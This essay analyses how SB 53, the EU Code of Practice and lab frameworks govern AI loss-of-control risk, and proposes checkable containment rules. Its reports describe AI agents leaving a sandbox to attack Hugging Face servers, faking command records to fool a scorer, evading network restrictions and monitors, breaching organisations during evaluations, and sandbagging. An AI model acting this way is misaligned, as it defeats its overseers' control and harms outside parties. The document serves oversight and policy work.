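SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the protection of model weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Omitting these internal-use risks would break the law, but covering them only superficially might not, because the law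 sets no minimum for thresholds or safeguards.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's April 2025 changes might well have met this requirement, since OpenAI published reasons for most of them.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The public sees less about risks from internal use, because developers send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

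California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. Late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis from the state Legislature. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is only about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law may have more effect through employees who assess these risks, since it protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

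Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less. If it commits to halting development when a model can replicate itself, it could face a penalty for continuing, while a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" carries little risk of one. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 aligned only partially or vaguely with ten principles for governing frontier AI, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure could adequately address catastrophic risk.

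Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control and the theft or exfiltration of weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Deception counts even without injury if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

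The July attack on 41 Hugging Face servers would be a borderline case for reporting under SB 53. Nobody reported any injuries, so the attack would probably be reportable only if it counted as deception. Some agents did fake records of their commands, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not OpenAI's monitoring, so the attack might not be reportable.

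SB 53 yields to any federal law that conflicts with and pre-empts it, so Congress could remove these duties. Other states can only add to them, so New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, can't release a developer from its obligations in California.

### Europe expects measurable tiers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the category currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

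The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it a voluntary tool. A developer that doesn't follow it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal). Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and the European Commission notes that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined, and that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it can argue for a different method of doing so.

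The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require any particular number of deaths. Possible causes include self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking.

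For each of the four risks, including loss of control, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers that are based at least partly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A signatory can use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's rule is to set no threshold for a risk it can't measure, whereas under the Code, difficulty of measurement is a reason to develop better tests and leave a larger safety margin. Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks they can't assess fully because the data are poor.

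The Code is also more specific than SB 53 about containment. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models, and every signatory must list insider threats among the threats its security is meant to stop. Signatories should also run models in sandboxes, or use another measure that achieves the same aim, to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. A company could probably still limit its defences against the most sophisticated human insiders, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it couldn't leave its own models out of its security planning.

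A signatory gives the EU's AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it, and a detailed report on each model by the time of release. The public may get only summaries, with sensitive details removed. A company must file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration, within five days of learning that its model was involved. Unlike in California, this applies even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI linked its model to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so if the Code applied to that incident, the report was due by 25 July.

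The Code sets no fine for breaking a framework, but a signatory that ignores its own framework weakens its case that it complies with Article 55. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would cost a developer far more than a $1 million penalty.

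### OpenAI's legal framework and its own

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet both sets of requirements. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it gives the AI Office. It has three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive or evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but is less capable than human experts | Shows basic awareness of its situation when prompted, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
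| 2 | Has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

One Tier 3 ability is to "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to the replication threshold that OpenAI dropped in 2025 because it considered the threat model immature. A year later, when it had legal requirements to meet, OpenAI wrote tiers that cover much of the same risk.

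OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. It calls its cyber thresholds "measurable" but doesn't use that word for these tiers. It also doesn't explain how to classify a model that works as well as an expert but can't evade monitoring. Tier 3 is especially hard to test for because a model reaches it when monitoring stops being reliable. The AI Office could reasonably ask whether these tiers meet the Code's requirement. OpenAI might reply that the Code accepts qualitative estimates of risk, and the full version of its framework may describe the tests in more detail.

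OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released and, "in some cases internally", to risks from models circumventing oversight. SB 53 lists circumvention as only one example of the internal risks a framework must address, so OpenAI's wording looks narrower than the law's. It is also unclear whether the framework would cover a model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind most of the July attack.

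OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in force beside the legal one, and the two treat loss of control very differently:

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal requirements | To set OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks |
| Scale of harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
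| Replication | An example under Tier 3 comes close | Research category with no threshold |
| Evading oversight | Part of Tiers 2 and 3 | Research category with no threshold |
| Specific safeguards at each level | None listed | Listed for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement |

For cyberattacks, the upper two tiers in the legal framework use almost the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader can look up which safeguards apply. For loss of control, the Preparedness Framework has no matching levels except for self-improvement. If a model reached Tier 2 because it could hide vulnerabilities from expert reviewers, the public documents wouldn't specify which safeguards OpenAI had to apply. OpenAI would have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and could not deploy the model if it wasn't.

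The Code requires a framework to describe, at a high level, the safeguards needed at each tier. OpenAI may have described them in the version it gives the AI Office, but the public can't check.

### Why keep two documents?

Anthropic also separates its legal obligations from its own policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves legal definitions like California's to separate compliance documents. An escaped model that caused $2 billion in damage might therefore be covered only by the compliance documents, not the policy.

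A lab has good reasons to keep its internal policy separate from its legal framework. The legal framework has to use each law's definitions, and lawyers will want it to include only commitments the company is certain it can keep. The internal policy can include ambitious goals and untested ideas without making them enforceable. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and may go beyond what the law requires. If the Attorney General could seek a penalty for every missed research goal, OpenAI would probably publish fewer goals.

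A developer can combine the two laws' requirements in one framework without much difficulty. METR (2025) drafted a sample that marks which clauses come from the EU Code and which from SB 53, and added examples of best practice. It is harder to decide whether to put voluntary commitments in a document that a state can enforce.

If a lab keeps its legal document separate from its operative policy, it may name a risk in the first but do nothing specific about it in the second. OpenAI has come close to this with loss of control. Its firmest safeguards against misalignment, however, are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI hasn't designated as its framework under SB 53. If critics again accused OpenAI of skipping those safeguards, as they did in February, it could argue that it hadn't broken its legally enforceable framework.

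That argument might fail. OpenAI writes in the legal framework that the two documents together describe its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework to learn how the company governs deployment. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they make them reasonably and in good faith. A company that publicly claimed to follow an internal policy it was ignoring could break this rule whichever document contained the policy.

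OpenAI could close most of the gap by stating, next to each loss-of-control tier, which safeguards apply. For example, Tier 2 could trigger the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI already requires for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity capability. The company could keep its research goals in a separate document.

### What developers still decide

A large developer covered by SB 53 can no longer publish a framework that omits the risk of models evading control, and it must assess that risk in its internal use as well as in its products. A signatory to the EU Code must also define risk tiers for loss of control. Neither has to give replication or scheming a separate category if it covers those risks under a broader heading.

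Developers also choose where to set their thresholds. In Europe they have to justify the choice to the AI Office, which could object to a threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. California requires only a description of the developer's approach.

SB 53 sets no standard for tests, but the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations that minimise the risk of sandbagging. It also normally requires qualified outside evaluators to take part. If a signatory searches early and still can't find any, it can go ahead without them but has to count their absence as additional uncertainty. This would matter if an outside organisation declined to assess a model's alignment because the model was so aware of being tested.

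Developers have similar freedom over safeguards. The Code has no general rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert, so a company could still adopt a much slower response.

The two sets of rules differ most on when a developer must stop. SB 53 requires a developer to halt only if its own framework does. Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. This is less strict than it sounds, because the signatory writes the criteria for "acceptable". But the rule has no exception for cases where competitors are careless, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies both allow for them. Even if its rivals would go ahead anyway, a signatory that wanted to proceed would still have to explain to the AI Office why its own model's risks were acceptable.

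## What can a lab promise without a measurable threshold?

A lab can make promises that don't depend on a reliable test for scheming or replication. The EU's Code of Practice follows the same principle by requiring developers to justify risks that nobody can yet measure well. A lab can promise to argue in writing that a model is safe enough before going ahead, to tie its safeguards to the access it gives the model, to publish its reasoning for outsiders to review, or to stop after certain warning events.

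| Commitment | What triggers it | Who can check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A planned step, such as continuing a training run or releasing a model | Anyone who can see the argument and its evidence | The company accepts its own weak argument |
| Safeguards based on access | A new permission, such as internet access or the right to change code | Anyone who can inspect permissions and logs | The model finds a route that nobody knew was open |
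| Publication with outside review | A date or a release | Reviewers with the full text, and the public for the rest | The review comes after the decision, or redactions hide the weak points |
| Duty to stop | An event, such as a model reaching a forbidden network | Anyone who can see the alerts and the record of stopped runs | Monitors miss the event, or staff explain it away |

### Making the case before going ahead

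A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

Safety cases reverse the burden of proof. If a lab has a threshold for scheming and its tests are inconclusive, it can proceed with the model because nobody has shown that the model crossed the threshold. A lab that needs a safety case can't rely on inconclusive tests and has to find another argument, such as showing that the model can't reach anything it could damage.

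Anthropic thinks a safety case should be a "clear and checkable argument", ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it considers a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible. Its policy moved towards such arguments in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The current policy also describes what a developer should be able to argue instead of giving fixed lists of future safeguards, which Anthropic found "overly rigid". Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

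### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

In mid-August, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online guide to the report, Anthropic made its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons. The risk is that a model carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic bases its case that this risk is low on three main claims, about what its models can hide, what it has already found, and what it could have missed.

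Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and so would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed. The most direct evidence about such a claim comes from hidden-task tests such as Meta's, where Claude Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor in about half of the runs in which it completed both its tasks.

Anthropic also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is the easiest of the claims to check because there are cases to examine, such as Claude models' breaches of three organisations during evaluations. But the claim covers only the misbehaviour that Anthropic has noticed.

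The remaining claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped Anthropic's notice. Anthropic's February report shows what kind of evidence can support this. Anthropic relied partly on prior expectations based on experience with earlier models, training incentives, and the difficulty researchers have in producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. It also cited its alignment assessment, which found limited misalignment in particular contexts but no dangerous, coherent goals.

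This evidence is sensible but indirect. If researchers struggle to build a subtly misaligned model on purpose, one is less likely to arise by accident. However, a very large training run might produce behaviour that nobody managed to produce in a smaller experiment.

Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the claim that it would have noticed severe misalignment. The claim about covert abilities will get harder to defend as models improve, and the claim about known misalignment doesn't cover hidden aims. That leaves Anthropic relying on its own assessment, but it lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument, and a model that recognises the assessment is the most likely to pass it undeservedly. Anthropic also warns that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

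The claims can also fail together, because a model that is good at hiding is both more dangerous and harder to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert abilities and a 5% chance that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment in it. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5%. But if only a model with strong covert abilities could hide severe misalignment from the assessment, the chance of both would be 5%.

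Severe but rare misalignment is another difficulty. A model that sabotages one kind of task once in ten thousand runs isn't pervasively misaligned, and Anthropic may not know about the sabotage. The argument then depends on the model being unable to do serious damage unnoticed.

Anthropic's overall assessment of risk has worsened over time. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models", and thought it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires it only to explain whether the benefits justify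 the risks, and names no rating at which it must stop.

The August report also shows how a written argument can go wrong over something fairly simple. rud.is reports that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, for eleven months and had to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk upward. Anthropic runs these classifiers itself, so they should be much easier to assess than a model's hidden aims. But the public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but now values them because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

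METR's published review of the August report covered the section on automated research. The misalignment argument received more outside scrutiny in 2025, when METR reviewed the whole pilot report. Anthropic (2025) gave METR the redacted passages and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

### Reviews at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation before any further frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

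The proposed documentation would cover how the developer trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, test their isolation repeatedly, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. It also wants them to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block further progress. So OpenAI's alternative to thresholds for dangerous abilities includes a threshold for whether the tests can be trusted.

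OpenAI would also hold particular people accountable for the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that any one could veto the run. The reviewers might include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Giving each reviewer a veto is better than having a group that only gives advice. But all the reviewers would work for OpenAI, and some would be judging projects that their careers depend on.

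The September proposal covered only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI described a broader process in which a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment |
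| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, if employees grant access | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | The tools and data of outside users | The same protections as internal deployment, with alignment and system-level controls increasingly important |

The order makes sense, since OpenAI gives a model little access while it knows little about the model. It also means OpenAI depends more on judging the model's alignment as the possible damage grows. The review before internal deployment may therefore be the most important, because the model then gains access to company systems and the public doesn't see the decision.

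OpenAI has shown that a lab can hold back a release based on judgement, without a published numerical threshold. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and not giving up too easily when a task gets difficult. Outsiders can't tell where OpenAI set that bar, or whether it will use the same one next time.

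Google's reviews start later. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant critical capability level. Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities.

Google's approach still depends on someone finding that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's September proposal would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly come out every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models. OpenAI's timing is the best of the three for containment, because an argument written just before release can't prevent an escape during training.

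### Safeguards that follow access

A lab can avoid much of the argument about a model's abilities by basing its safeguards on the model's permissions. For example, it could require logging for a model that only reads documents, isolation for one that runs code, and human review of each change a model makes to monitoring software. Each safeguard would apply as soon as the lab granted the permission, regardless of the model's test scores.

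An auditor could check most of this without knowing anything about the model's aims, by comparing a list of permissions with a list of required safeguards and checking a random sample of changes for human review. Anthropic and Google already make some duties depend on how a company uses a model, but neither publishes a full list of permissions and matching safeguards.

The main weakness is that a model's permissions may not match what it can reach. OpenAI did not mean to give the agents in the July incident a route to the internet, and a network error gave another model one in September. OpenAI now looks for such routes by having its strongest models try to get online, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a sensible test, but a model that deliberately underperformed could leave weaknesses unreported, so people and conventional security tools should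 look for them too.

Permissions that may look harmless separately can also add up. For example, a company might let one agent write code and another approve it. If both agents run on the same model, that model can change the company's systems without a person's involvement. A commitment based on access should therefore cover what all copies of a model can do together.

### Stopping after a warning event

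A duty to stop depends on something that has happened, so the lab doesn't have to predict whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model got round its network restrictions on 20 September. It has since built a control that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

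Such a stop is justified even if the model had no bad intentions. When a model reaches a network it shouldn't be able to reach, the isolation has definitely failed, whereas a failed test for scheming may well be a false alarm. The next model might also use the same gap in the isolation for something worse.

The difficulty is deciding how much to stop. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A separate 11-day halt for each incident would leave the company idle for 880 days. A workable rule would stop only the affected runs after a small breach and all runs with the same weakness after a serious one.

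This kind of rule can also discourage a company from looking for breaches, since it never has to stop for one it doesn't detect. The remedy is to also promise a level of monitoring and publish how many runs the monitors covered. Staff may also see an event and dismiss it, as happened at OpenAI in June. Automatic stops help because someone then has to justify restarting. Even a company that keeps its promise perfectly will stop too late if the first event anyone notices is the catastrophe, so the rule can only supplement isolation.

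A company also needs to decide when it may restart. Before redeploying one internal model, OpenAI added safeguards and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It did something similar with the Hugging Face incident, and Business Today reports that the new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. A replay shows that the safeguards would catch the same behaviour again, but a model might behave differently next time.

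### When the author is also the judge

The obvious objection to replacing thresholds with arguments is that a company can nearly always produce an argument. If a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that passes half of a set of tasks, an outsider with the results can see whether the company complied. When the company writes a safety case, it chooses the evidence, sets the standard for that evidence, and judges whether it meets that standard. Anthropic could raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" without breaking any promise.

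Defenders of safety cases can reply that companies judged their own thresholds too. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists only internal bodies that could approve Google DeepMind's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The companies also wrote the thresholds, and several rewrote them before any model had clearly crossed them.

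A numerical threshold doesn't solve this problem if outsiders can't check it. Shortly after Amodei set out his proposals for legislation, OpenAI proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores using internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

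The reply shows that thresholds were less firm than they looked, but they still give critics a standard set in advance. OpenAI had described its Critical level before July 2026, so Nathan Calvin and other critics could compare the attack with that description and argue publicly that the model had reached that level. If a company writes a safety case and the standard for judging it at the same time, critics have no earlier standard to compare it with.

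A company can largely correct this by stating in advance what would defeat its argument. Anthropic could say, for example, that if its assessors fail to catch a model that colleagues have secretly trained to misbehave, it will stop claiming that it would notice severe misalignment. It would then have to find a different argument for the model it wants to release, or hold that model back. Outsiders could hold the company to this commitment even without a precise measurement of scheming.

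### What independent review would add

Outside reviewers can check facts that the public can't see, such as how much activity the monitors covered or whether a redacted passage contains the weakest part of an argument. They can also disagree in public. Anthropic's policy handles this fairly well once a full review begins. It bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, lets them see nearly everything, and asks them to publish their disagreements and judge whether the redactions matter to those disagreements.

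But Anthropic must get a full review only if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and has redactions that would prevent an outside researcher from assessing its conclusions. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.) A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's November finding that it had met that threshold rested on what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether its next report will need a full review.

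Timing also limits what a review can do. Anthropic sends a Risk Report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report shortly after the launch. Criticism that arrives after a launch can improve the next decision but can't stop a model already in use.

OpenAI is trying to bring reviewers in earlier. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as embedded assessors. As Mowshowitz explains in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining these claims:

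- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. A safety case about scheming needs claims about these subjects.

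Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the assessors "employee-like access" in September, but they have less than that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

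Von Arx's objection is especially important for containment. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk freely to staff might have explained the agents' message board to the people responding in July, but one who saw only approved documents probably couldn't have.

Apollo can still publish unfavourable findings. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and can't establish independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

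Reviewers would also be more useful if they had a common standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to help companies develop practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute isn't trying to impose requirements, so for now a company that disagrees with its reviewers can go ahead anyway.

### A containment commitment that outsiders could check

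A lab could adopt the following rules now. They combine a duty to stop, outside review and safeguards based on access. The time limits are suggestions.

1. The company will apply these rules to every model that can run code or use tools, in training, testing and internal use, whether or not it plans to release the model.
2. Until a model passes a safety review for wider access, the company will run it only in environments with no route to the live internet or to other company systems. The company will record each exception, with a reason and an end date.
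3. The company will monitor all of the model's tool use, and keep records that neither the model nor the staff running it can alter.
4. If a model gets outside its permitted environment, the company will stop the affected runs within an hour and all runs with the same weakness within a day, whatever the model's reason.
5. The company will restart those runs only after an outside reviewer confirms that it has fixed the weakness and that its monitors detect a replay of the incident.
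6. A reviewer with no financial interest in the company will have access to the records and to staff, and may test the isolation without notice. Every three months, the reviewer will publish the number of runs, the share that the company monitored, and every breach, exception and stop.
7. The company will publish any change to these rules at least 60 days before the change takes effect.

The rules cover unreleased models because the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release. They apply to models that can use tools, so nobody has to decide first whether a model is dangerous. A reviewer can look for missing runs by comparing the company's list of runs with its records of computing use.

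The isolation rule allows exceptions because some research needs outside data. Recording the exceptions lets a reviewer see whether they have become routine. A model can have wider access after it passes its review, but the rules on monitoring and stopping still apply.

With complete monitoring, the company can't avoid having to stop by not looking. The records have to be tamper-proof because a capable model might try to hide what it did, and staff under pressure to finish a run might be tempted to alter them.

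The duty to stop applies whatever the model's reason, so nobody has to settle whether it was scheming or just trying to finish a task. A company with a control like OpenAI's, which takes 35 seconds, should be able to meet the one-hour limit. The longer limit for other runs gives engineers time to find out which ones share the weakness, so the company doesn't have to halt every run.

Having an outside reviewer confirm the repair before a restart protects against hurried fixes. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Successfully replaying an old incident shows only that the monitors can detect that incident, so the reviewer may also run tests without notice.

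The quarterly figures would let outsiders calculate how often breaches happen, which they can't do from a list of incidents alone. The reviewer could withhold technical details that might help an attacker, but would still have to report that a breach occurred.

The notice period gives employees, customers and regulators time to object before the company weakens a rule. California's SB 53 doesn't require advance notice, but if these rules were in the company's official framework under that law, the state could seek a penalty if the company broke them.
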